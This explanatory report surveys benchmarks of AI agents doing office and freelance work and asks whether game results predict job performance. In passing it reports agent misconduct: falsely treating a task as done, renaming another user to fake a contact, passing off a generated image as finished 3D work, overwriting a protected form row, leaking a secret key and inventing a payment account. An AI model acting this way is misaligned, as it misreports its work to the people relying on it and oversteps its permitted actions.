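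### A simulated software company

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tests agents in a fictional software start-up with a code repository, shared files, a project tracker and a chat service. Language models play the other employees. The 175 tasks cover programming, project management, personnel, finance and administration. Each task has several checkpoints, such as whether the agent extracted the right data or asked the right colleague. Short programs check most of the checkpoints, and a language model judges the rest.

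The best agent in the first runs completed 24% of the tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 30.3% in 2025, at about $4 a task. Agents did better at programming than at finance and administration, although many people would find filling in a spreadsheet easier than fixing a program. Xu and colleagues suspect that AI companies have concentrated on coding, and that models have less office work to learn from because firms keep their records private.

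Some of the failures had little to do with technical skill. One agent asked a colleague whom it should introduce itself to next, got a name, and treated the task as finished without contacting that person. Another could not find the person it needed to question, so it changed a different user's name to that person's name.

These models are now old, and nobody had people attempt the same tasks, so the 30% can't be compared with a human score. Most newer tests are built from work that a professional has done or timed.

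### One document or a whole project

OpenAI's GDPval, the test with the 74% score, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Experts created the tasks, which take a professional about seven hours on average. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to use a spreadsheet of prices to prepare a quote for a prospective client. Other experts compare the AI's work with a human's, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or call it a tie.

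At GDPval's launch in September 2025, the best model won or tied a little under half the time. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, with 60% wins and 14% ties. A different setting of GPT-5.2 scored 71%, but with only 50% wins. The ranking of two models can therefore depend on how ties are counted.

Work can win a comparison and still not be ready to use. An expert might prefer a clearly laid-out quote to a clumsy one even if both contain a wrong price. Brand and Burnham note that little is known about how the judges were encouraged to think like paying customers instead of going by appearances.

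The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) has a stricter standard, and the top score was 4%. Its 240 projects were collected mostly by paying freelancers for samples of their past work. Each comes with the client's brief, the necessary files and the freelancer's finished product. On average, the projects took people 28.9 hours and cost $633, though half took less than 11.5 hours and half cost $200 or less.

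Reviewers decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work, and whether it meets the brief at least as well as the freelancer's. An animation that is excellent for 50 seconds and then breaks off would fail. When the benchmark launched, the best agent, Manus, met this standard on 2.5% of projects.

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the test's leaderboard page, reports that reviewers agreed 94.4% of the time. This is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable, because almost every project failed when the test launched. Two reviewers who each passed 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time.

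The projects are real but not a fair sample of office work. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that required talking to the client, and work that reviewers could not easily inspect in a web viewer, such as the parts of a website that users never see. That left a lot of design, audio and video work. An agent that cannot edit a video might still do a bookkeeper's work well, so the low scores are weaker evidence about bookkeeping than the test's name suggests.

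*APEX-Agents* (2026), from the company Mercor, is closer to a conventional office. Its 480 tasks come from investment banking, consulting and corporate law. The agent has to find what it needs in a folder that also holds duplicates and files from unrelated projects. In one task, it must decide whether the data exposed in a breach counts as personal data under European law. A language model checks each answer against a list of facts.

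Gemini 3 Flash had the highest score at launch, 24.0%, and Opus 4.6 reached 30% in February 2026. These tasks take a person only about two hours, less than a third as long as GDPval's, yet models did much worse on them. The cluttered folders may be part of the reason. Mercor's experts also revised the tasks to make them harder for models, so they may be harder than ordinary work at a bank. Brand and Burnham suspect that the harness, with its 79 special tools, held the models back.

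### From 2.5% to 15.8%

Scores on the Remote Labor Index have since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5, which correspond to 38, 20 and 15 of 240 projects. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, dates the improvement to July 2026 and gives a slightly higher top score of 16.1%.

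The harness improved at the same time. The first agents had one hour per project and little relevant software. The new ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and, where needed, a powerful graphics processor. A second agent reviewed the work like a demanding client and sent it back for changes. Nobody has published scores for the older models in the new harness, so we can't tell how much of the rise is due to the models.

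The comparison between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 is better because both used nearly the same harness. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and Opus 4.8 had $50, but Fable 5 also costs more to run. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 differ by only five projects, which could easily be luck.

In one example published by the Center for AI Safety, a client wanted an engagement ring redrawn with a differently shaped stone. Fable 5's ring looked much better than the earlier models', but the prongs that hold the stone were too crude for a professional design. In another example, a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive but fake picture that it had made with an image generator. Its actual 3D model was a misshapen block without textures.

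A reviewer has to open the 3D file to catch that. The organisers tried to save money with an AI judge, which they adjusted until it agreed with human reviewers about older models. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, whereas human reviewers had passed 6.25% and 8.33%. It still ranked the models roughly correctly, so a judge like this can help track progress, but it would lead an employer to greatly overestimate how much work is usable. The problem is probably smaller in *APEX-Agents*, where the judge mostly checks facts in a written answer.

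### An expense claim that took 493 steps

*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) tested agents on 108 jobs on a desktop computer, with the agents working from screenshots. The median job takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. Some depend on messages that arrive while the agent is working, and in others the agent has to ask a simulated user for missing information.

In one task, an academic has been to a conference and given a talk at Stanford, and wants the university to reimburse the costs. The agent has to work out how to claim them using only a policy document, an email inbox, a bank account, some files and the university's expenses website.

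By step 9, the agent had found the policy's accounting codes, such as 10120 for conference flights. It then read the receipts, including one that listed four nights at $461.50 each, a service fee of $260.61 and taxes of $247.38. The agent needed the total, $2,353.99. At step 139, it opened an old claim to find the employee number, which was not in any of the emails. It later checked the charges against the bank account and wrote a small program to put the evidence into three attachments. It submitted the claim at step 492.

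The claim had some wrong details about the daily allowance, and a few images were missing from the attachments. It scored 0.76 out of 1. The agent handled the parts that look difficult, such as combining five applications and writing a program, but failed because it did not apply every detail of the policy when filling in the form.

This was typical. Across the models the researchers analysed, agents devoted less than 7% of their activity to recovering from and repairing mistakes. If the agent had reread the policy before submitting, it might have noticed the missing images.

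Agents can be careful, though. In another job, an agent filling in a visa application noticed that the applicant's savings were $6,000 short of the requirement, so it stopped before signing and asked the user. When the user supplied a new bank certificate, the agent pointed out that its details looked suspiciously like the old one's.

Agents had more trouble when the task changed partway through. In one purchasing job, the manager raised the hardware spending limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and switched suppliers after the agent had started. GPT-5.5 overwrote a protected row of the order form. Opus 4.7 kept the form intact but missed one of the approvals. An agent playing Pokémon never faces this problem, because the rules for winning a badge stay the same throughout.

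### Why 20.6% and 72.6% are not comparable

Opus 4.8 had the best score in the original study, at 20.6%. A later figure for GPT-6 Astra is 72.6%, but the two numbers measure different things, so Astra did not necessarily complete more than three times as many jobs.

Each job in OSWorld 2.0 has about 27 checkpoints, and the agent gets a score between 0 and 1 for the share of the points it earns. *RSIAgent* (2026), a later paper that uses the test, sets out the two ways of combining these scores. If sᵢ is the score on job i, and there are N jobs:

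partial credit = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) ÷ N

full completion = 100 × (number of jobs with a score of exactly 1) ÷ N

The expense claim adds 0.76 of a job to the partial-credit total and nothing to the full-completion total. Opus 4.8's 20.6% is its full-completion rate, while Astra's 72.6% includes partial credit. With partial credit, Opus 4.8 scored 54.8%, so Astra's lead is about 18 points, not 52. This comparison assumes that both did the same jobs. *RSIAgent* used an August version of the test with only 82 of the 108 jobs, so newer scores may come from a different set.

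We can't tell from Astra's partial-credit score of 72.6% how many jobs it finished. The share could be anywhere from zero, if it earned 72.6% of the points on every job, to 72.6%, if it did some jobs perfectly and made no progress on the others. For Opus 4.8 we have both the partial-credit score and the share of jobs finished, and they imply an average score of about 43% on the jobs it did not finish.

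Tests also award partial credit differently. In TheAgentCompany, half of a task's score depends on finishing it and the other half on progress, so the expense claim would get 0.38. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 39.3% there with partial credit, and the same work would score 48.3% under the OSWorld 2.0 formula.

Full completion better shows whether an agent can work alone. For example, a finance department will return a claim with missing evidence, even if the rest is correct. Partial credit is more relevant if a person will finish the job, but it overstates the time saved if that person must recheck everything to find mistakes.

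Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 by about five points in partial credit and nearly eight in full completion, but wrote six times as much text. XLANG Lab and collaborators found that extra computing mostly increased partial progress, and that the Opus models' main advantage was turning that progress into finished jobs. Opus 4.8 cost about $72 a job, or roughly $350 for each job it finished. GPT-5.5 cost just under $200 per finished job, but finished only 13% of jobs. A person earning $50 an hour would cost $80 for the median job.

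These scores also leave out damage that the checkpoints do not cover. One agent uploaded a company's code along with a secret access key. Another had 398 megabytes of free disk space and downloaded 372 megabytes of audio, which led to the disk filling up.

### Newer results

Agents' Last Exam covers a wider range of professional work. According to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), it has more than 1,000 tasks from experts in 55 fields, and agents can use both the screen and typed commands. Programs and AI judges compare the results with hidden reference answers. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* reported that the best agents completed about one task in four when the exam came out.

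In Snorkel AI's late-2026 leaderboard for *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which covers 122 public tasks, Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first with 45.9% of tasks passed. GPT-6 Astra passed 42.6%. With partial credit, they scored 77.4% and 73.1%. Astra's partial-credit score is 30.5 points higher than its pass rate, so its partial credit on OSWorld 2.0 is a poor guide to how many jobs it finished there.

The leading models on this list scored within a few tasks of each other and ran in different harnesses, so their order means little. The rise in scores since launch probably reflects real improvement, but the test version has changed, and anyone can now train on the public tasks.

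| Test | Tasks | Judges | Best early score | Latest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany | 175 in a simulated firm | Mostly programs | 24% | 30.3% (Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025) |
| GDPval | 1,320, mostly documents | Experts choosing between two versions | Just under 50% wins or ties | 74% wins or ties (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects | Experts deciding whether a client would accept the work | 2.5% | 15.8% (Fable 5, July 2026) |
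| APEX-Agents | 480 in banking, consulting and law | A language model with a list of facts | 24.0% | 30% (Opus 4.6, February 2026) |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 108 desktop jobs | Mostly programs | 20.6% full completion, 54.8% partial credit (Opus 4.8) | 72.6% partial credit (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Agents' Last Exam | 122 public tasks in v1.1 | Programs and AI judges | About 25% | 45.9% full completion, 77.4% partial credit (Gemini 4 Carbon, late 2026) |

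The gap between two models also depends on the kind of work. Fable 5 completed almost twice as many freelance projects as Opus 4.8. But Artificial Analysis (2026) found almost no difference between them on 657 routine tasks in simulated business software, such as Gmail, Salesforce and Slack. Fable 5 met 48.6% of the objectives without breaking any of the business's rules, and Opus 4.8 met 48.5%. A design studio might have good reason to pay more for Fable 5, while a sales team that wants its customer records updated might not.

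### Short jobs can be hard too

Agents generally do worse on software tasks that take people longer, which is the basis of METR's time horizons. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 showed a similar pattern on OSWorld 2.0, finishing 20% to 24% of the jobs that take a person under 45 minutes and none of those that take more than 163 minutes.

In the Remote Labor Index, by contrast, models did about as well on long projects as on short ones, or slightly better. The Center for AI Safety explains that models can do some work in minutes that takes people hours, such as digital art, but still can't do some jobs that people do quickly, such as transcribing music. The figures for each project length are rough because models succeeded so rarely, and an average over such different work would be hard to interpret even with more successes.

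Short jobs in OSWorld 2.0 were often difficult. Of the jobs that take a person less than half an hour, only 11% were easy for agents and 44% were hard. In one, the agent had to choose a hotel room while an advertisement drifted around the screen. It repeatedly failed to close the advertisement because the close button moved between the agent's screenshot and its click.

Turn-based games don't show this weakness, because they wait for the player to move. Most office software also waits for the user. Only six of the 108 jobs involve a screen that keeps changing, so the weakness should matter more for monitoring live video than for matching invoices.

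An employer choosing work for an agent therefore needs to consider both how long the work takes a person and whether one mistake can spoil the rest of it, as it can in the long OSWorld 2.0 jobs.

### A simulated shop and a real one

Claude has run a vending business both as a game and as a real job. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, published the game, Vending-Bench, in early 2025. The agent starts with $500 and pays a daily fee for its machine. It has to find suppliers, order stock by email and set prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with about $2,200 on average, more than the one person who played.

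Some of its runs failed, however. The agent would assume that an order had arrived before it had, try to stock the machine, and conclude that something had gone badly wrong. In one run, it tried to report the daily fee to the FBI as a crime. A later version of the game added suppliers that overcharge or fail to deliver. In early 2026, Opus 4.6 finished a simulated year in that version with about $8,000.

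*EcoGym* (OPPO's AI Agent Team, 2026) introduces an open version with more than 600 products. The agent can take four actions a day for a year. A hidden formula determines each product's sales from its price and the season. Gemini 3 Pro ended with an average of 11,272, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 1,844 and GPT-5.2 with 1,062.

The team also had the models run a simulated content platform and work as simulated freelancers. Gemini 3 Pro did well at everything, but Sonnet 4.5 was the best of the nine models at running the platform and the worst at freelancing.

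In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers in the company's chat system, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves. The business started with about $1,000 and was worth less than $800 by the end.

Much of the loss came from dealing with customers. Employees talked the agent into discounts, and it gave some things away. When they asked for tungsten cubes, it bought a batch and sold them below cost. It also ignored an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. For a while, it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. Around 1 April, it claimed it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer.

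The simulation had already shown that Claude could run a business sensibly for weeks and then act on something it had made up, and that its results could vary a great deal between runs. The invented account and the blazer fit that pattern, though nobody could have predicted them in detail.

The game did not reveal the problem with discounts, because its customers were simulated with a formula. The formula reduced drink sales when prices rose, but it didn't include customers complaining that someone else got a better deal. An agent could therefore make a lot of money in the game and still be easy to exploit in a real shop. The real shop's customers were Anthropic employees who enjoyed testing the agent's limits, so an ordinary shop might have lost less.

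Anthropic continued the project with newer models, better tools and a second agent as manager. By the end of 2025, the business had mostly stopped losing money, but employees could still talk the agents into bad ideas. Anthropic changed the model and its harness together, so the improvement doesn't show how much a better model alone would have helped.

### What happens at work

In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, a researcher gave agents tasks from his own job. He counted a task as done only if he would want to use the result. One task was to copy an article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and to the newsletter service Substack. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser with a built-in agent, copied some of the article to Substack but made a mess of the footnotes. The researcher gave a 10% chance that an AI could do the whole task, even very slowly, by the end of 2026, and a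 50% chance by mid-2028.

Copying an article is far simpler than doing the research behind it, but every detail has to be correct, including the footnotes. The researcher also did not expect to lose his job as soon as AI could do the tasks he had chosen. Brand and Burnham make a similar point about the tests they reviewed. Each task comes with complete instructions, and the agent gets one attempt, without discussing what the client wants. They think high scores would lead workers to spend less time producing things and more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already do.

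Surveys suggest that firms are adopting agents faster than they are profiting from them. In August 2026, McKinsey reported that 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But only 37% of respondents saw any effect of AI on earnings, the same share as before. The two figures cover different groups, and neither measures how well the agents work. A firm can take a year or more to reorganise around a new tool, and gains could also have grown at firms that were already benefiting without changing the 37% figure.

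OpenAI has more direct evidence from its own research staff, who have early access to its best models and know how to use them. It reported in September 2026 that a person still had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. Such a task can still save the researcher a lot of time if the intervention takes ten minutes. But the agent would have failed most of those tasks under the rules of the Remote Labor Index, where nobody steps in to help, unless it could have recovered by itself.

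## Do game results predict results at work?

Newer models usually beat older ones at both games and office work, so the two kinds of score will rise together even if neither ability helps the other. Similarly, shoe size predicts reading ability in schoolchildren because older children have bigger feet and have had more lessons.

A more useful test compares models at about the same general level. Suppose two models come out in the same month and do equally well at maths, coding and science, but one is much better at games. Their game scores would help an employer choose between them only if, across many such pairs, the model that is better at games also tends to be better at office work.

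### Three models on the same two tests

The table compares three models from 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, run in ARC Prize's Standard harness, and on the desktop jobs in OSWorld 2.0, scored with partial credit.

| Model | ARC-AGI-3 | OSWorld 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | About 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | 54.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 72.6% |

The three models rank in the same order on both tests, but that would happen one time in six even if the rankings were unrelated. Astra is also the newest of the three, so we would expect it to lead on almost any test.

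The gaps between models on the games don't match the gaps on office work. Astra's game score is about 42 times Opus 4.8's, but its office score is only a third higher, and Astra may have done a slightly different set of desktop jobs. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both scored close to zero on the games, yet Opus 4.8 finished 20.6% of the desktop jobs and GPT-5.5 only 13%. The games in ARC-AGI-3 were too hard to separate those two models, so the results would have told an employer almost nothing about which to choose.

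A proper study would need many more models. If the true correlation between game and office scores, after allowing for general ability, is 0.5, which is fairly strong, a study would need about 30 models to have an 80% chance of detecting it. It would need about 85 if the correlation is 0.3. The models would all have to use the same harnesses, and preferably be released within a short period. SpireBench tested 20 models on Slay the Spire, and EcoGym tested nine on simulated businesses.

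In EcoGym, Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first in one business simulation and last in another. If a model's rank can change that much between two simulations from the same team, a single game is unlikely to predict how well the model does office work in general.

### How much do all the tests have in common?

Epoch AI measured how similarly AI benchmarks rank models. It used rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The median across pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, such as a maths test and a coding test. Models' ranking on one benchmark therefore predicts their ranking on a benchmark in a different category nearly as well as on one in the same category.

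Epoch warns that the wide spread of release dates inflates these figures. METR's time horizons, for example, cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart rank the same way on almost any test. Some pairs of benchmarks also share only five models, so their rankings of those models would have to be identical to pass the usual test of statistical significance.

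Epoch combines the benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the typical benchmark has a correlation of 0.90 with it. If a game and an office test each had a correlation of 0.9 with general ability, and nothing else in common, their correlation with each other would be about 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, which is above Epoch's median. The calculation is rough, partly because the index includes the benchmarks it is compared with, but it shows that general ability alone could produce a correlation of 0.75 between a game and an office test.

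To build the index, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) assume in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* that each model has one number for its capability, and that each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which describes how quickly scores rise as models improve. They then fit these numbers to scores from about 40 benchmarks and 200 models. They accept that one number oversimplifies capability. Epoch AI adds that a specialised model can get a low index score and still be very good in its own field, so an employer who needs only bookkeeping shouldn't choose a model by its index score alone.

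Other researchers have also found a general factor. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found positive correlations between all 28 pairs of eight benchmarks across 39 models. His models date from 2019 to 2025, so the same warning about release dates applies. The *ADELE technical blog* describes two studies from 2023, one of which found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) while the other found only one. The number of factors seems to depend heavily on which tests and models are analysed.

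### What is left after general ability

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* comes closest to the comparison an employer would want. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that explains the most variation between models, then finds a pattern in the remaining variation.

The first sum explains about half of the variation, and every test in it has a positive weight. One of those tests is BALROG (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024), a suite of six games built to test long-term planning and exploration. The games range from simple grid puzzles to NetHack, a dungeon game that people take years to master. BALROG's weight is 0.27, compared with 0.30 for a test of hard science questions and 0.23 for a test of software repairs. On this evidence, doing well at games reflects general ability about as much as doing well at science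 or programming does.

Once Epoch removes that general ability, a smaller pattern remains. In it, TheAgentCompany, the simulated start-up, has a weight of 0.42, two tests of using a computer have weights of 0.35 and 0.37, and a test based on Factorio, a game about building factories, has a weight of 0.33. Tests of hard maths and understanding video have negative weights. So models that are unusually good at Factorio for their general level also tend to be unusually good at simulated office work. This fits the idea that games predict work, but agents play this version of Factorio by writing programs, so the shared skill may be coding.

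BALROG is not among the tests with large weights in this second pattern. In the original BALROG results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o made almost the same average progress, 32.6% and 32.3%. But on Epoch's second pattern, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is among the five highest models and later versions of GPT-4o are among the five lowest. An employer could not have seen that difference in the BALROG scores.

Doing better at Pokémon Red seems to go with a lower ranking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, which never finished the game, are also in the top five, while GPT-5, which finished it, is in the bottom five. However, the models used different harnesses, and GPT-5's low position may reflect its skill at maths more than any weakness in office work.

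The second pattern is also only borderline significant. Many models lacked scores on some tests, so Epoch filled these in using the most similar models, which can make related models look more alike than they are. The five models that scored highest on the pattern were all Claudes, which gave it its name, so it may mostly reflect what one company chose to train its models for.

The article uses this to distinguish two explanations for the general factor, both of which would produce similar benchmark scores. In what it calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at everything, so a developer who improves it gets better results on every task. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and companies pay to improve each one.

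For office work, the difference between the two explanations matters most on tasks that companies haven't trained their models to do. If the deep explanation is right, a model's win at an unfamiliar game is a good sign that it can handle a firm's peculiar payroll procedure, because both depend on the same ability. If the contingent explanation is right, models might improve at both the game and ordinary payroll for years without getting better at the peculiar procedure. The author took this uneven improvement as slight evidence for the contingent explanation. He suggested testing the question with an unusual benchmark that models couldn't have seen in training, though outsiders can't be sure what would count as unusual.

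### Correlations in the game suites

*lmgame-Bench* (2025) compared eight models' scores on each of five games with their scores on 20 other benchmarks, which covered subjects such as physics, maths, coding and language, but not office work. Scores on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, correlated strongly with maths and coding scores. Scores on Ace Attorney, a courtroom game with a lot of dialogue, correlated with language scores.

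With eight models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant. Comparing five games with 20 benchmarks produces 100 correlations, so several would probably pass that threshold by chance even if no game result were related to any benchmark result.

The researchers also tried to predict each game's ranking from five groups of benchmarks. Their formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.93 with the real ranking for Sokoban and 0.86 for the matching game Candy Crush, but only 0.25 for the number puzzle 2048. The two high figures are weaker evidence than they look, because with eight models, a formula with five freely chosen weights and an offset would reach about 0.83 on average even if the inputs were random numbers. None of the published weights is negative, which suggests the researchers restricted them, so random inputs would probably have done somewhat worse.

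*lmgame-Bench* also shows how a poor test can distort a correlation. Without a harness, 40% of the runs by models that could see images did no better than random play, and scores that are mostly noise can't correlate well with anything. With the harness, 86.7% of all runs beat random play, and the differences between models became clearer.

In the courtroom game Ace Attorney, models initially did better when their output resembled transcripts that fans had put online. This correlation disappeared after researchers disguised names and reworded the text, and the new ranking matched the models' reasoning ability more closely. Someone looking at the original results could have mistaken memory of the game's script for a skill useful to a law firm.

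*Orak* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) covers more kinds of game, with 15 models tested on 12 commercial games, including Pokémon Red, Slay the Spire and Stardew Valley. Eight people also rated how much each game needs abilities such as planning, logical reasoning and handling errors. Many offices need those abilities too, but the ratings describe what people think the games require. A model may win in some other way, as GPT-5 did when it beat Pokémon partly by training one creature and neglecting the rest.

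### Scores without equal units

Gregory Lewis raises a more basic problem in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. Unlike a degree Celsius, a point on an AI test does not represent the same amount everywhere on the scale. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but the scores don't show that they are 50% better.

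The Epoch index doesn't solve this. It assumes that scores on every benchmark rise along the same S-shaped curve, and uses that curve to turn percentages into units of capability. For example, if a benchmark has a slope of one, a model that scores 88% on it is three units above a model that scores 27%. Lewis points out that other curves could fit the data just as well and would give different distances between models. The order of the models would stay much the same.

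Lewis argues that capability doesn't rise in proportion to time horizon, even though hours seem to be a better unit because their length is fixed. By the figures he uses, Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 has one of 719. If capability did rise in proportion, the step between those two models would be bigger than all the progress in AI before them, which Lewis thinks is absurd. His explanation is that the time a person needs grows exponentially with a task's difficulty, so a steady gain in ability produces an exponential gain in hours.

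The logarithm of the time horizon correlates fairly well with the Epoch index, and researchers have found similarly shaped trends in many other kinds of work, though they measured these less carefully. But an agent with a 12-hour horizon in software can't necessarily do 12 hours of accounting. METR has repeatedly warned that results on its fairly tidy software tasks don't carry over directly to other work.

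General scores don't have equal units, which makes it harder to tell whether a model is unusually good at games for its general level. Suppose three models have general scores of 130, 140 and 150, and win 20%, 45% and 80% of their games. A straight line from the weakest to the strongest predicts that the middle model will win 50%, so it looks slightly poor at games. Another reasonable scoring method might keep the same order but give the middle model 136. The line would then predict 38%, and the model's 45% would look unusually good.

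Comparing models with nearly equal general scores mostly avoids this problem, because there is little difference to measure. But it leaves fewer models to compare, so a study would take longer to find a real effect.

### Training a model on games

A more direct way to test for transfer is to train a model on a game and see what else improves. Researchers compare the trained model with the same model before training, so differences between model releases can't explain the result. Several teams have done this with small open models.

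In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had models play copies of themselves at noughts and crosses, Kuhn Poker (a very simple form of poker) and a negotiation game, so each model's opponent improved as it did. They then tested the models on eight sets of questions, mostly in maths and science. As a control, they trained another copy to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model.

| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
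|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Every model's average score rose after self-play, although none of the games taught any maths. For the smallest Qwen model, Kuhn Poker alone gave 9.4 of the 10.5 points gained. Liu and colleagues used another model to analyse the reasoning and found that patterns from the game, such as working through each case in turn, also appeared in the maths answers.

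The last two models improved much less, by 2.0 and 1.4 points. Developers had already trained them to follow instructions or to reason, whereas a "base" model has only learned to continue text. Much of the base models' improvement may have come from learning to give usable answers. In a game called Pig Dice, the smallest Qwen model won 0.2% of its matches before training and 97.6% after training on noughts and crosses, which has no dice. An ordinary instruction-trained model also won 97.6%. The agents that companies sell have already had a lot of instruction or reasoning training, so the last two models' results are the better guide to what games would add.

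Training against a random opponent made performance collapse, and training against a fixed Gemini model helped less than self-play, so extra training alone doesn't explain the benefit of self-play.

In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a model that can read images to play Snake, in which the player steers a growing snake towards apples without hitting anything. The model's average score on three groups of tests rose from 49.1% to 62.3%. About 70% of that gain came from arithmetic questions about pictures of 3D blocks. The score on that group rose from 54.9% to 82.6%, while geometry improved by about ten points and other maths by less than two.

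The controls were fairly good. When Xie and colleagues used random moves instead of correct ones as the training target, the average reached only 49.4%. Imitation training on the same game data lowered the average to 47.2%. The Snake prompts included mathematical hints, such as how to calculate the distance to an apple, but the average still reached 59.5% without them.

The claim that training on games can beat training on maths needs more caution. A model trained on two games, the second about rotating objects, beat a maths-trained model by 28.7 points in geometry. But the maths-trained model scored 53.1% on one geometry test and 3.8% on the other, where the original model had scored 45.6%. This drop looks more like a problem with the format of its answers than a loss of ability in geometry.

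None of these tests involved office work. The closest was a set of questions about scanned documents, on which the model trained on both games scored 92.7%, down from 95.7%. The drop is small, but it would matter more than the coloured blocks to an employer who wants an agent to read invoices.

*lmgame-Bench* used tasks closer to office work. It trained a small Qwen model on simplified versions of either Sokoban or Tetris, then tested the model on tasks that included shopping on a simulated website and writing database queries.

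| Test | Before | After Sokoban | After Tetris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, small board | 11.3 | 24.2 | 13.3 |
| Tetris, one kind of piece | 9.0 | 17.6 | 49.5 |
| Stacking blocks, 2D version | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
| School maths, one attempt | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| Database queries | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |
| Online shopping | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |

The improvement in shopping is the best evidence here that practising a game can help with something like office work. The agent has to search, compare products and choose one that fits a request. But training and testing used the same style of prompt, so the model may mainly have learned to take one valid action after another. Training it on a trivial task with several turns would help to separate this effect from any improvement in planning.

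Writing database queries is also much more like office work than Sokoban is, and the model got worse at it after training on either game. An analyst who needed sales figures from a company's database would have been better off using the model without the game training.

The maths result also partly conflicts with the other experiments, since neither Sokoban nor Tetris helped. But the model already solved nearly 90% of the school maths problems, which left little room to improve. Independent replications of these methods on the same models would show more clearly which gains are reliable.

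Park and colleagues report that small models improved at maths and using websites after training on game records from larger models such as GPT-4o. But those records include the larger models' reasoning. The small models could have learned from it to reason better about any subject, so the improvement may have little to do with the games.

### Puzzles and better controls

Experiments with logic puzzles support the idea that a model can learn something general from a narrow task. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) trained a small model only on puzzles, then gave it 32 attempts at each of a set of very hard maths problems. The model solved 36% of the problems at least once, up from 16% before the training. An earlier project had mixed maths problems into its puzzle training, so nobody could tell whether the puzzles or the maths had helped.

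Thirty-two attempts are far more than most office workers get. If all the problems were equally hard, the improvement would mean that the success rate on a single attempt rose from about 0.5% to 1.4%. That is a large relative gain, but the model would still be useless to someone who needed the right answer the first time and couldn't check it.

*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) tested whether the content of logic training matters. In one control, the model earned rewards for using the right format, whether or not its answer was correct. In another, it earned rewards at random. Its average on eight other tests hardly changed with format rewards, from 49.39 to 49.36, and fell to 48.06 with random rewards. So learning to solve the problems seems to matter, at least for logic problems.

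An employer would also want to know whether training on games improves a model more than other training would. *GlyphBench* (2026) trains one model on games, one on maths and one on coding, then compares them on Reasoning Gym, another set of reasoning problems. The same experiment would give much better evidence about office work if the final test used expense claims.

### Which came first?

Anthropic's revenue and programmers' use of Claude both grew through 2025, but no Claude model finished Pokémon Red until May 2026. Finishing the game therefore can't be a requirement for doing valuable work.

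In this case, Claude's progress through the game was a better guide to improvement in coding work than the win, which came later. Opus 4.5, the first Claude model to get past three badges, came out in November 2025, when Willison says coding agents became dependable.

The order was different at OpenAI, where GPT-5 finished Pokémon Red months before that turning point, with a different harness. Because the order differed between the two companies, the dates can't show that progress in games leads to progress at work, or the reverse. Revenue is also a poor measure of what agents can do, because it depends on prices, marketing and how many people have heard of the product.

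The largest jump in games came in 2026, when the best ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 0.50% in March to 62.7% in September. Scores on the Remote Labor Index and Agents' Last Exam also rose that year, partly under changed test conditions, but by far less.

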